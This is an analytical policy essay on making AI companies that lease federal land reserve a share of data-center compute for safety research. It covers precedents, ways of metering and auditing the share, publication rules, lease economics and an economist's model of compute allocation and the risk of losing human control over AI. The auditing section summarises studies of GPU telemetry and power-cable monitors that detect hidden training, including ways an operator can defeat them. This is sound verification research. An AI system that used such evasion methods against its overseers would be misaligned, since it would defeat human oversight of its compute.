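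The current administration wants some AI safety research. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan recommends that the National Science Foundation, DARPA and CAISI prioritize research on interpretability, human control of AI, and robustness against attack. An agency could describe a set-aside as computing time for those priorities. But the plan also recommends removing "extraneous policy requirements" from federal support for semiconductor factories, and an official who agreed might consider a clause reserving compute to be another such requirement.

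### Reserving a percentage of research money

The Human Genome Project, the public effort to read the human genetic code, reserved part of its budget for research on ethical, legal and social questions. James Watson, its first director at the National Institutes of Health, promised this money early in the project, and the share was initially about 3 percent. In 1993 Congress required the institutes to spend at least 5 percent of their genome research budget on these questions.

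Watson chose the first number before anyone could have known how much research the subject needed, but the set-aside protected the money well. A budget office can check whether 5 percent of a grant budget went to a program far more easily than an outsider can check how OpenAI used 20 percent of its compute. The program also paid lawyers, philosophers and social scientists, most of whom would not otherwise have worked on the genome, so the laboratories could hardly have met the requirement by relabeling their ordinary genetics, as an AI company might relabel its ordinary engineering.

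The program's influence on policy was less certain. In 1992 a House committee argued that the program lacked a good way to turn research into policy and called for an independent body to review the issues. The same agency funded both the genetics and the research into its consequences, which made independence an awkward subject. Scholars later disagreed about how much effect the program had. Nobody could compare the project with an identical one that had no such program, so any estimate depends largely on judgment.

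The Small Business Innovation Research program is much larger, and economists have studied it more rigorously. A 1982 law requires federal agencies with large research budgets to spend a minimum percentage of their outside research funding on small companies. Congress set the minimum at 0.2 percent at first and raised it in stages to 3.2 percent by 2017. Each agency sets its own topics and chooses winners by competition. The gradual start gave agencies time to find good applicants. A compute set-aside could likewise start at 2 or 3 percent of a site and grow as more safety researchers learn to use it.

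Two studies of the program reach different conclusions about whether its grants paid for research that companies would not have done otherwise. The economist Scott Wallsten estimated in 2000 that companies with these grants cut their own research spending by about as much as they received, which would mean that public money largely replaced private money. To account for agencies' tendency to choose companies that would do well anyway, he used differences in how much grant money was available to each kind of company.

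In 2017 another economist, Sabrina Howell, compared companies that barely won an Energy Department grant with companies that barely missed one. The two groups were probably very similar, so later differences between them are more likely to come from the grant. A first grant roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, from about 10 percent to 19 percent. It also led to more patents and revenue, and the effects were stronger for companies that had trouble raising money elsewhere.

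The two economists studied different companies and measured different outcomes, so both may be right. A grant may add little when a company can already pay for its research, but may make the work possible when it can't. This favors giving a lease's reserved compute to university groups and small institutes that have few chips, rather than to the tenant's own safety staff. An agency could also copy Howell's method by ranking the applicants for reserved compute and later comparing what those just above and just below the cutoff produced. It would need many applicants to learn much, and it would have to judge the research directly, since venture capital and patents are poor measures of whether a project has made AI safer.

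## Technical evidence: defining, metering and auditing the share

A lease that reserves 5 percent of a data center could give researchers very different amounts of computing, depending on what the 5 percent measures. Data centers already keep most of the records an auditor would need to check the amount. Checking whether the computing served safety research is much harder. The AI Futures Project has proposed making companies publish the work so that nobody has to make that judgment.

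### Five percent of a gigawatt

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, equated 10 gigawatts of AI capacity with 4 to 5 million GPUs, the most common type of accelerator, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Taps Nvidia in $100B Compute Pac*. At that ratio, a 1-gigawatt site would hold 400,000 to 500,000 GPUs, and a 5 percent set-aside would be 20,000 to 25,000. If those ran every hour of the year, they would provide 175 to 219 million accelerator-hours. The upper end of each range corresponds to 2 kilowatts per accelerator, the figure used in the earlier examples.

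Few sites are that large yet. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks data centers, lists only two with more than a gigawatt of computing equipment: Colossus 2 in Memphis and the New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic.

A lease for a "1 gigawatt" site needs to define whether that figure means IT power, the electricity that the computing equipment can draw, or total power, which is 20 to 50 percent higher because of cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI ranks sites by IT power. Its *Methodology* assumes 1.4 watts of total power for every watt of IT power, except at sites run by the largest cloud companies. At that ratio, a site with 1 gigawatt of total power has 714 megawatts of IT power, so a 5 percent share is 36 megawatts rather than the 50 it would be if the gigawatt meant IT power.

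Chips also differ in how much work they do per watt. Epoch AI compares sites by the number of Nvidia H100 chips needed to match their computing capacity. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has the equivalent of about 1,019,000 H100s on 824 megawatts, while New Carlisle has about 818,000 on 1,037 megawatts. Fifty megawatts would give researchers the equivalent of 62,000 H100s at Abilene's ratio and 39,000 at New Carlisle's.

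Counting chips creates a different problem, because the tenant could hand over its oldest ones. Suppose half of a site's 500,000 accelerators are new and three times as fast as the rest. If researchers get 25,000 old ones, they have 5 percent of the chips but only 2.5 percent of the computing power. Counting in H100 equivalents would correct for this, but that unit measures only peak arithmetic speed and ignores memory and the links between chips, which matter a lot for large models. The simplest solution may be to reserve 5 percent of each generation of chips, counting only those in working order.

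### Idle hours

According to Epoch AI, data centers use on average 60 to 80 percent of the power they could draw, because of idle time and maintenance. A tenant might therefore offer researchers the hours that nobody else wants. If 20 to 40 percent of the 4.38 billion accelerator-hours at a 1-gigawatt site were idle each year, the tenant could, without turning away customers, supply the 219 million hours of a 5 percent set-aside using between an eighth and a quarter of that idle time.

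If the lease applied the 5 percent only to idle hours, researchers would get 44 to 88 million hours. These figures are rough because an idle chip still draws some electricity and nobody can use a chip under repair.

| What researchers get at a 1-gigawatt site with 500,000 accelerators | Accelerator-hours a year |
|---|---|
| 25,000 accelerators, reserved all year | 219 million |
| 5 percent of idle hours, if the site is idle 40 percent of the time | 88 million |
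| 5 percent of idle hours, if the site is idle 20 percent of the time | 44 million |
| 25,000 reserved accelerators that researchers keep 19.8 percent busy | Equivalent to 43 million fully used hours |

The last row uses the average for a 219-GPU university cluster described in *DeepShare* (2026). The cluster's managers gave each group of users a fixed monthly quota. Groups submitted jobs in bursts, mostly during the day, and once they had used up their quotas, chips sat idle while other jobs waited. At that rate, a year-round reservation would provide no more computing than a share of the leftover compute.

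Low use seems to be normal when researchers have machines to themselves. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026) estimates that use in academic settings is typically below 30 percent without shared scheduling, because researchers use their machines heavily during experiments and very little in between. The reserved share would support more work as one pool, in which any approved group could use chips that another group had left idle. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) suggests going further and letting independent jobs share a chip, since many clusters give each job exclusive use of its GPUs even when it needs only part of their capacity.

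Leftover hours are also less useful than reserved ones because of where the idle chips are. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) cites a study of Alibaba's clusters to explain that idle GPUs are plentiful in total but often sit in separate machines, lack the ordinary processors they need to work with, or are reserved by a user. A safety experiment that needs 5,000 linked accelerators for 30 days would use 3.6 million accelerator-hours, less than 2 percent of the reserved total, but it could not run in thousands of three-hour gaps on scattered machines.

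Leftover hours work well for jobs that can stop and restart as chips become free, such as running the same short test of an AI agent 10,000 times. The lease could therefore reserve most of the share as one linked block that researchers book in advance, and let the tenant supply the rest from idle time.

The lease must also specify whether reserved hours that nobody uses count toward the tenant's obligation. Counting only used hours would put the tenant in breach whenever researchers left some unused, but counting every offered hour would let the tenant offer chips at a day's notice and take credit when nobody was ready. A fair rule might give the tenant credit for hours it offered well in advance, and let it sell any that researchers had not claimed by a fixed date. The government should still ask for the totals of both offered and used hours, because a large gap between them would mean that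 the set-aside was too big or too hard to use.

### What an auditor can observe

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues (2024) examined what companies that rent out computing power can learn about their customers' work. They interviewed six such companies and found that many useful records already exist because the companies need them for billing and maintenance.

| Type of record | Examples | Do hosts already collect it? | Can customers distort it? |
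|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Whole cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, though probably at some cost in speed |
| Individual machine | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some hosts do | Partly, though probably at some cost in speed |
| The work itself | Code, data, training settings | No, and hosts normally cannot inspect it | Not applicable |

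Billing and allocation records are enough to check how much compute researchers received. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes similar audits for export controls. For each customer, the host would multiply the number of accelerators by their peak speed, the seconds they were active and the fraction of peak speed they achieved, and would report the total twice a year. The same calculation would work for a set-aside. It gives newer chips more weight and would show if a reserved cluster had barely run.

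The reliability of these records depends on who keeps them. If a separate cloud company owns the chips, its invoices are good evidence, because it wants to charge for the right number of hours. If the AI company owns the chips and a developer such as Carlyle owns only the building, the developer can measure little more than electricity use. The auditor then has to rely on the AI company's own records, and would need to inspect its systems.

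Outsiders cannot check the reserved share from a distance. Epoch AI warns in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that about one in five of its power estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4, an error much larger than a 5 percent share. Even when Epoch AI knows a site's exact capacity, it often cannot tell which companies use the site or how much each one uses.

Other researchers have tried to identify the type of work a chip is doing without seeing the code. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature, power and memory use. Using 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, the researchers taught a program to distinguish training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. It wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the other work as training. When they disguised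 the training in ways the program had not seen, it caught most attempts but only 43 percent of the kind that was hardest to detect. An operator that controls the software might also fake the readings.

A sensor on the power cable avoids the risk of faked readings. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cable to a single Nvidia H200 and took 930 five-second recordings. They separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, largely because power drops briefly when training updates the model. Disguising training as inference slowed the training by 28 to 69 percent. But the auditor needs physical access to the machine, and nobody yet knows how well the method works on other types of chip.

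Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded a chip's supply current while it did the work its operator had declared, then used a monitor that raised an alarm whenever the current differed from that reference recording. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. However, an operator who added about 90 seconds of training to the roughly half-hour reference recording could make the monitor miss one kind of hidden training completely.

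One false alarm every 8.8 hours is impressive for one chip, but 25,000 chips triggering alarms independently would produce about 2,800 false alarms an hour. A real system would probably combine readings from chips working on the same job. Heim and colleagues thought even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting a customer to a regulator. Kimpson's method works best when the declared work rarely changes, as when a company serves one model. Researchers change their experiments often, and each new kind of experiment might need its own recording.

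### Safety and capability research look alike

None of these methods shows what a research project is for. Suppose two teams each use 1,000 accelerators for a week to train the same model further. One team rewards it for admitting mistakes, the other for solving programming problems. Their chips would do much the same arithmetic and draw much the same power. Safety research also uses plenty of inference, for example to test an agent thousands of times, so inference on reserved chips would not prove that the company was serving customers.

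The tests of disguised training also have limited relevance to a set-aside, because a company that wanted to misuse the reserved chips could train openly and call the work safety research.

The research plan gives an auditor more evidence of whether a project is safety research. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), most AI research tries to show what a system can do, usually on average, while alignment research has to show what nobody can make it do, even in the worst case. If a model passes 99.9 percent of its tests, a capability team might be satisfied, but a safety team should study the 0.1 percent it failed. An auditor could ask each team which dangerous behavior it is trying to rule out and what result would show that it had failed to do so.

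This would expose some obvious relabeling but would not settle cases where the same method both prevents harm and improves a product. Some useful safety work, such as examining how a model stores information, doesn't aim to rule out any particular behavior. A company could also easily learn to write research plans in the approved language.

Technology may eventually help with narrower questions, such as whether a company ran a particular safety test. Some chips have a protected area that can confirm facts about a job without revealing its code or data. Heim and colleagues suggest that a company could use this to prove it had run the test, though in 2024 nobody had fully demonstrated the method in commercial use. Somebody would still have to decide which tests deserved the compute.

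### Publication in place of a judgment of purpose

*How to pace the US frontier*, published by AI Futures Project in August 2026, proposes a way around this difficulty. The government would require leading AI companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25 percent for transparent safety research. That would leave no more than 5 percent for making their models more capable. AI Futures Project wants to slow AI development, so the limit on capability research matters to it as much as the extra safety work. The group calls the proposals tentative and says it spent most of a week on them.

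These compute floors apply to a whole company, so they would change much more than a set-aside at one site would. Judging by its spending in the first half of 2026, Anthropic would have to more than double the share that goes to customers, from at most 27 percent, and raise the safety share about sixfold, from roughly 4 percent.

The AI Futures Project would forbid companies to train on customer data or buy data generated by outside AI systems, to keep them from using the customer share to improve their models indirectly. Auditors with extensive access inside each company would check how it used its compute. If penalties were harsh enough, employee interviews and whistleblower protections might be sufficient.

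The safety floor would start at around 5 percent, low enough that little would be lost if companies spent all of it on capability research. Companies would have to publish the results and code of every job they ran on that compute, except for code exempted in advance, such as code that reveals how a model is built. A researcher who wanted to withhold more could appeal to outside auditors, who would see the complete records and make sure that any capability advance became public. Once the rules seemed to produce safety research without much capability progress, the floor would rise to perhaps 25 percent. At a 1-gigawatt site, that would be an increase from 25,000 to 125,000 accelerators.

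The argument is that companies have a financial reason to spend reserved compute on safety if they must publish the results. Suppose a company spends $10 million of reserved compute on a better training method that would be worth $30 million if it stayed secret. If the company must publish the method, it pays the full cost and its competitors get the benefit for free. It would do better to spend the reserved compute on safety and use its other chips for research it wants to keep secret. The auditor's job is also much easier, because checking that a company published its research takes less judgment than deciding why the company did the research.

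I think this is a good argument, but it's weaker for some companies than others.

A developer that already gives its models away loses little by publishing how it made them. Any company can also use a new method for a few weeks or months before publishing it, unless the rule sets a short deadline. Requiring publication also doesn't ensure that the research is additional, since a company could use the reserved share for safety research it already planned to publish.

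Publishing everything also takes effort, because researchers run many small trials that fail, and somebody would have to record them in a form others could use. An auditor would also need to know that nothing was missing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes devices that would record a digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a cluster. An auditor could later demand a sample of the data, confirm that it matched the fingerprints, and have a secure facility check it. For a set-aside, that check could compare the sample with what the company had published. The design is still a proposal, and comparing job records with published results would probably be enough for a lease.

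### What publication would cost

The main drawback is that safety research may become less relevant. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a company that has to publish its code will not want to use its best training methods in the reserved experiments. The company's researchers might then study an older model with simpler code and miss a problem that appears only in the newest one. Allowing more redactions would lead companies to use their better code, but would also make it easier to hide capability research. The group is unsure how much redaction to allow, which is one reason it wants to try a minimum of 5 to 20 percent before relying on the rule.

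Some safety results are also dangerous to publish. A team might find a reliable way to make many companies' models explain how to build a weapon, and the companies would need time to fix their models before the method is published. Foreign competitors can read published work too. The AI Futures Project considers full openness less attractive for the United States alone than as part of an international agreement, and partly for that reason it limits its domestic rule to safety research.

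A company could instead donate the compute to outside AI safety nonprofits. This would keep the company's code out of the experiments, and a nonprofit has less reason to use the compute for improving a competitor's product. But the donor could choose a friendly recipient, or one too small to use the gift. A lease could prevent this by letting an independent panel choose the nonprofits and applying the same publication rule to them.

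### Auditors who judge purpose

The AI Futures Project regards outside auditing as a competitive alternative to publication. Auditors would confirm that the compute went to safety research and estimate how much the company could gain by using any capability advances in its own models. The government would then adjust the floor according to those gains. Companies could keep their code secret and experiment on their best models, but the auditors would have to make difficult judgments that publication avoids.

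They would also need much better access than outside evaluators usually get. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, a staff member of METR, which assesses the risks of advanced AI, described the difficulties of a recent study of several AI companies. METR had to justify each question in advance by linking it to a specific risk, so it could not simply ask a company to describe its training process. Company lawyers reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact anything they wanted. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss the information.

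An auditor working under those conditions could hardly tell whether a safety project was secretly useful for the next product. The lease would have to let auditors read internal plans, question researchers and follow up on whatever they found. METR has had employee-level access to systems at Anthropic, so companies can agree to something like this. The AI Futures Project also suggests using AI systems as auditors, because an operator can erase an AI's memory of what it read once it has reported. That would protect company secrets, but somebody would have to check that the AI auditor was reliable.

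For a first set-aside on federal land, publication looks like the better test. The leasing offices of the Army and the Energy Department are not equipped to judge alignment research, but they could check whether a paper and its code had been published. Auditors could handle requests for secrecy, a much smaller job than judging every project.

A set-aside also avoids the need to clearly define a company's compute, which the company-wide floors require, because the auditor only has to measure what is in the building at the leased site. Google and Meta together own roughly a third of the world's AI compute and divide it among leading AI models, cloud services and other internal uses, according to Epoch AI. If Google could count its cloud customers' computing toward the 70 percent floor, it might meet much of the requirement without changing how it develops AI.

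### In-house teams and outside researchers

In-house safety teams can use the reserved chips immediately. They have the company's strongest models, the code that trained them, and engineers who can run experiments on thousands of accelerators. They can also study a model before its release, when a discovery could still change it. But their managers decide what they work on and may not welcome a result that delays a product. Additionality is also hardest to achieve when the chips are used in-house.

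Outside researchers are more independent and more likely to add work that would not otherwise happen, but they often have few resources beyond their ideas. The *DeepShare* cluster served a university's researchers with 219 GPUs, and a reserve of 25,000 accelerators would be more than 100 times as large. Most academic groups have never run anything on that scale. Without money for engineers, they would probably use the chips badly, and an agency could mistake their difficulties for a lack of interest in safety research.

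Researchers also need access to models, because chips alone would not let them find out whether a company's unreleased model hides its mistakes. The company could let approved researchers test the model and further train copies of it through a controlled connection, without receiving the model itself. This would protect the company's most valuable property while letting researchers use the reserved chips for experiments that outsiders cannot now do.

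A lease could give most of the reserved hours to outside researchers and the rest to joint projects with the company's own staff. The company would still have a strong incentive to offer outsiders an old or weakened model, so the lease should specify how soon they get access to the best model running at the site.

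## Calculations and models: who pays and how companies respond

A developer considering a federal site will compare it with the best private site it could get instead. It will accept a set-aside only if the federal site is still the better deal afterward. The largest share of compute a lease can reserve is therefore:

> (rent saved + yearly value of opening earlier − extra yearly costs of the federal site) ÷ yearly cost of the site's compute

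With plausible numbers for a 1-gigawatt site, this comes to a few percent. A company might agree to reserve much more if its own staff could use the reserved share, but only because it could fill that share with safety work it already does elsewhere.

### How large a share a lease can carry

Companies don't publish what a gigawatt of compute costs per year, but two rough estimates agree fairly well. The Paducah project's reported $100 billion for 1.8 gigawatts comes to about $39 billion of equipment and $17 billion of construction and power per gigawatt. If the equipment lasts four years and everything else lasts 25, the annual cost is about $10.4 billion per gigawatt, excluding interest and staff.

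The other estimate is based on Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, which was $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, added up the company's deals and put its capacity at about 2 gigawatts at the start of the year. Four quarters of spending at the second-quarter rate, divided by 2 gigawatts, comes to $11.1 billion per gigawatt per year, or less if capacity had already grown by spring. The examples below use $10 billion.

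Rent hardly matters at this scale either. At the earlier figures of $50,000 an acre and a rent of 6 percent, the Army's 1,200 acres at Dugway would rent for $3.6 million a year. That would pay for 180 of the 500,000 accelerators at a 1-gigawatt site.

Opening earlier is worth far more. Ben Della Rocca, who led the White House's work on Biden's 2025 order, said in ChinaTalk's *Energy* that AI companies could earn a "large financial premium" by opening six to twelve months sooner. He gave no figure, but if the site's revenue exceeds its compute costs by 30 percent, or $3 billion a year, opening a year early brings the developer an extra $3 billion at the start, while the set-aside costs it money every year of the lease. To an investor who wants a 10 percent return, $3 billion at the start is worth about $330 million a year for 25 years, the initial term of the Army's newest leases.

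Adding the rent brings the site's advantage to $334 million a year, which is 3.3 percent of $10 billion. The developer could give up 33 megawatts, or about 16,500 accelerators, before a private site became the better choice.

An assumed profit of 30 percent may be too low when AI companies are short of compute. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 82 percent more than it spent on compute and infrastructure. That 82 percent is a generous upper figure for profit, because the company also has to pay staff and cover other costs, and a developer would get only part of the gain.

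| Time the federal site saves | Maximum share if compute earns 30 percent above its cost | Maximum share if it earns 82 percent above its cost |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.3 percent | 9.1 percent |
| 6 months | 1.7 percent | 4.6 percent |
| None | 0.04 percent | 0.04 percent |

Even in the most favorable case, a site can support less than the 10 percent reservation used in earlier examples. A site that saves no time can support almost no reservation.

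These figures assume the developer loses only what the reserved chips cost. If the site is full and customers are waiting, the developer also loses the profit those chips would have earned. With a year saved, the maximum then falls to 2.6 percent in the 30 percent case and 5.0 percent in the 82 percent case.

If the duty lasts 50 years, the 3.3 percent falls only to 3.1, because investors today care little about costs that far away. A duty that ended after ten years could be 4.9 percent. That might suit safety researchers better, since many of them expect the most dangerous period to come soon.

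The federal site may also cost more. RAND found that powering a gigawatt-scale site costs about as much as building the data center, so energy might make up about $8 billion of the $17 billion per gigawatt at Paducah. If the federal site needed 20 percent more energy infrastructure than the private one, the extra $1.6 billion would equal $176 million a year. The maximum share would fall from 3.3 percent to 1.6 percent for a site that saved a year, and to zero for one that saved six months.

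Whether federal land saves any time is also uncertain. Della Rocca argued that it does because a developer avoids many state and local land-use permits, but he acknowledged that federal requirements replace them. A lawsuit claiming that an agency skipped part of its environmental review can stop a project while the court decides. A new transmission line takes ten years on average, according to IFP's Tim Fist in the same interview, so choosing a site that already has one may save more time than any change to the permit rules.

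IFP's argument for tying security rules to federal help also applies to a compute set-aside, but only while the help is worth more to developers than the compute they must reserve. If the reserved compute is worth more, developers will build on private land and researchers will get nothing.

An agency that demands too much could therefore get less compute than one that asks for little. Suppose there are ten 1-gigawatt sites, and developers would accept reserving at most 1 percent of capacity at the worst site, 2 percent at the next, and so on up to 10 percent at the best. A uniform 10 percent rule would fill one site and yield 100 megawatts, while a 5 percent rule would fill six and yield 300. If the agency could get the maximum from each site, it would have 550 megawatts. That potential gain is the main reason to let developers bid the share.

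### Whether the developer or the Treasury pays

Who pays for a set-aside depends largely on how the agency sets the rent. If an appraiser sets it at $3.6 million a year, the developer keeps nearly all of the site's $334 million advantage. The developer then pays for a 2 percent set-aside, which costs $200 million a year, out of that advantage.

If developers compete by offering the highest rent, the Treasury pays for the set-aside. Two developers who both value the site at $334 million more than their alternatives will bid the rent up toward that amount. With a 2 percent set-aside in the lease, they will stop at about $134 million. The government gets $200 million of compute for researchers but collects $200 million less in rent. The Army has said it wants to maximize its financial return, so its real estate office might see the set-aside as a $200 million loss.

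AI companies would probably pay little of the cost as long as they could rent similar space elsewhere. A customer that has to give up 2 percent of its chips at the federal site would ask for a lower price there. If every large site were full, the developer could pass more of the cost on to AI companies, whose own customers would then bear some of it through higher prices or longer waits.

### Why a site rule may add nothing

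Suppose an AI company has 5 gigawatts of compute, 1 gigawatt of it on federal land. It already uses 200 megawatts for safety research, or 4 percent of its total, which is the rough estimate for Anthropic's share. A 5 percent duty at the federal site would require 50 megawatts there, or 1 percent of the company's total.

As in the earlier example of a 10-megawatt duty, the company can comply by moving existing safety work to the federal site, and its total stays at 200 megawatts. Some jobs would be hard to move because they need particular chips or data, but the company needs to move only a quarter of its safety work. Gan quotes Anthropic's filing for its share sale, which describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool," so moving work may be routine.

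The duty forces the company to do more safety research only when the reserved share exceeds all the safety work the company could move into it. For this company, that threshold is 200 megawatts, or 20 percent of the federal site. Under the most favorable estimate above, a developer would accept at most 9.1 percent. Without restrictions on who uses the reserved share, any set-aside small enough for a developer to bear in full would therefore be too small to add research.

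The limits calculated above apply only if the company gives up the compute. If it can meet the duty by moving existing work, even a 15 percent duty adds little burden beyond the move itself. An agency that receives several eager bids at 15 percent should therefore ask who would use the chips.

As companies grow, they can more easily meet the duty by moving existing safety work to the federal site. 22V Research expects Anthropic to grow from 2 gigawatts to more than 30 by the end of the decade, though it warns that the timing is imprecise. At 2 gigawatts, a company that uses 4 percent of its capacity for safety has 80 megawatts of such work, so a duty above 8 percent of a 1-gigawatt federal site would add safety work. At 30 gigawatts, the same share is 1,200 megawatts, more than the whole site could hold.

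A small company could be different. If its only data center is on federal land and it spends 1 percent on safety, a 3 percent duty makes it triple its safety research. But it may have few people who know how to do the work.

### Baselines, outside users and floors

One remedy is for the lease to set a baseline, requiring the company to keep its existing 200 megawatts of safety research and add 50 more. But a baseline fixed in megawatts would soon have no effect if the company grew. If it doubled in size while keeping 4 percent of its compute for safety, as it would have done anyway, it would have 400 megawatts of safety research, far above the 250 required. Setting the baseline as a percentage of the company's compute avoids this problem.

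The measurement problem is harder to fix. In this example, the duty equals one percentage point of the company's compute. If the company reports that it uses 3 percent of its compute for safety when the true figure is 4 percent, its baseline falls by 50 megawatts and the duty requires no additional safety compute. The company could also easily make an error of that size by accident.

Reserving the compute for outside users avoids most of this. The company can't fill the share with its own staff's projects, so the agency doesn't need to know how much research they were doing before. The company might still cut back on its own research because outsiders were now covering some of the same subjects. If it cut 20 megawatts, the net gain would be 30. To make up for the lost in-house work, the outsiders' 50 megawatts would need to be at least 40 percent as productive per chip. That is not a demanding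 standard, though they might fail to reach it if they had only old models to study.

A compute floor applies wherever a company's data centers are. A 5 percent floor on 5 gigawatts is 250 megawatts, 50 more than before, and the requirement grows with the company. The floor adds nothing at a company that already uses 6 percent of its compute for safety research, but a duty to reserve compute for outside users would add to that company's total.

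| Rule | Added safety compute at 5 gigawatts | Added if the company doubles to 10 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent of the federal site, in-house work counts | 0 MW | 0 MW |
| The same, plus a baseline of 200 MW | 50 MW | 0 MW |
| The same, plus a baseline of 4 percent of all compute | 50 MW | 50 MW |
| The same, outside users only | 50 MW, less any cut in in-house work | 50 MW, less any cut in in-house work |
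| 5 percent floor on all compute | 50 MW | 100 MW |

The table assumes that the company would spend 4 percent on safety without any rule and that it accepts the lease. The second assumption is doubtful because fifty megawatts of compute cost about $500 million a year, more than the $334 million that a one-year head start is worth in the 30 percent case. The federal site would need to save a company about 18 months for it to agree to a 5 percent duty that added research it would not otherwise do.

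A floor in a lease has the same problem, because the company can avoid it by building on private land. A floor in a statute, such as the AI Futures Project's proposed 25 percent for safety, would apply wherever the company built. The most workable lease would probably reserve 2 or 3 percent of compute for outside users, at sites that clearly save a developer time.

### Gan's model of a company's compute

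A company that does more safety research has to do less of something else, and a lease doesn't specify what. In a November 2026 paper, Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, considers whether the compute should come from customers or from capability research. Gan models one AI company and a regulator that controls how the company divides its compute.

The model covers the period from the first AI that can fully automate coding to one that beats top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. At the start, the company devotes 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Its total compute doubles every six months. If it keeps its starting shares, the period lasts 18 months.

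The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. In each month, the danger is:

> (danger of running a model this capable + danger of each further advance × speed of progress) × reduction from safety knowledge

Slower progress spreads advances over a longer time without making each one safer, and it prolongs the danger of running existing models. But it also gives researchers more time to learn how to control the next model. Safety knowledge accumulates throughout and reduces all later danger by the same proportion.

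The speed at which the company gains that knowledge depends on the safety share:

> Learning speed = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5 percent)

Raising the share of compute from its starting level of 5 percent to 14.8 percent almost triples the compute and increases the speed of learning by 36 percent, from 1 to 1.36.

The regulator minimizes the chance of catastrophe, subject to two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months of average service. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a competitor might otherwise take the lead.

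### When each source is cheaper

If customers provide all the extra compute at a constant rate, their share can fall from 45 to 35.2 percent before the loss of services reaches the limit. Gan measures the value of services by the square root of the compute used to provide them, so a 22 percent cut in compute reduces that value by only 11.5 percent. At that limit, the safety share rises to 14.8 percent, no new capability is delayed, and the modeled chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 58 percent.

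Each percentage point of compute taken from capability research delays the end of the period by about 0.11 months, or just over three days. Halving the research share delays it by only 4.1 months, because progress at any given level of compute slows by about 30 percent rather than by half, and the company's compute keeps growing in the meantime.

Starting from that customer-funded allocation, taking another percentage point of compute for safety from capability research reduces danger 25 percent more than taking it from customers, because it leaves more time to learn before stronger models arrive. Whether that extra benefit is worthwhile depends on how much customers lose from the delay.

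Once the period is over, the company no longer needs capability research. If customers can use all the compute this frees, their share rises to 95 percent, and every month of delay keeps them from a large improvement. Taking a point from research then deprives customers of 68 percent more services than taking it from them directly. A 25 percent gain in safety does not justify a 68 percent greater loss of services, so it is better to take the compute from customers.

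If customers can't use any of the freed compute, perhaps because the company built it for training and it serves customers poorly, their share stays at 45 percent. Delay then costs them much less. Taking a point from research also becomes about 6 percent cheaper than taking it from customers, as well as more effective.

The cheaper source of the next unit of safety compute is capability research if customers would receive less than 63.5 percent of the compute after the period ends, and customers if they would receive more.

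That threshold depends on the size of the sacrifice. As customers lose more compute, they value each remaining unit more. Once they have given up about 30 percent of their services, taking compute from capability research sacrifices less value than taking more from them, even if they could use everything afterward.

Which source is cheaper also depends on how the company divides its compute now. If capability research starts with more than about 64 percent, it is always the cheaper source at the 11.5 percent limit, because losing one percentage point causes less delay when the share is large. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. Gan concludes that extra safety compute at such a company should come from capability work. But the 73 percent also includes free users and other internal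 uses, so the research share could be below 64 percent.

The least certain input may be how much customers value additional compute. Gan assumes, without measuring it, that this value rises with the square root of compute. If the value of extra compute falls faster than that implies, the burden falls on research in every case. If it falls more slowly, customers bear the burden even when they can't use the freed compute. Gan cites estimates of the demand for AI services that suggest it falls faster, but they describe short-run reactions to price.

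If a lease required a company to set aside 50 megawatts, the company, rather than the government, would decide whether to serve fewer customers or run fewer experiments. It would presumably cut whatever is least profitable. The AI Futures Project's floors would reserve compute for customers as well as for safety, so the cut would have to fall on capability research.

### Why early spending helps

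In Gan's results, timing matters more than a small research cut. The best schedule that takes compute from customer services starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research and gradually drops to 5 percent by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint. Customers lose no more services than under the constant 14.8 percent share, but the modeled chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, compared with 58 percent under the constant share.

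Knowledge gained early protects against all the danger that follows. Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the rise in capability, so research done in the first months is ready before most of the danger arrives. Reserving compute early also takes less away from customers, because the company then has fewer chips and weaker models to serve them with.

If the chance of catastrophe without extra safety work is 25 percent, the schedule lowers it to 14 percent, calculated the same way. The schedule removes about 49 percent of the accumulated danger in both cases, but the drop in percentage points is smaller here because there was less danger to begin with.

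If the regulator can also cut capability research, the result improves by less than one percentage point at this limit on lost services. The improvement is larger when customers can give up more services, and the best time to cut is again near the start.

This conflicts with the usual practice of starting a new requirement low and raising it over time. The AI Futures Project would start its safety floor at about 5 percent and raise it later, and the small-business research program also grew in stages. Starting low makes sense when nobody knows whether the rule works or whether enough researchers can use the compute. Gan's model leaves out the time the government would need to learn this, and it assumes that the company can immediately turn a third of its compute to useful safety research.

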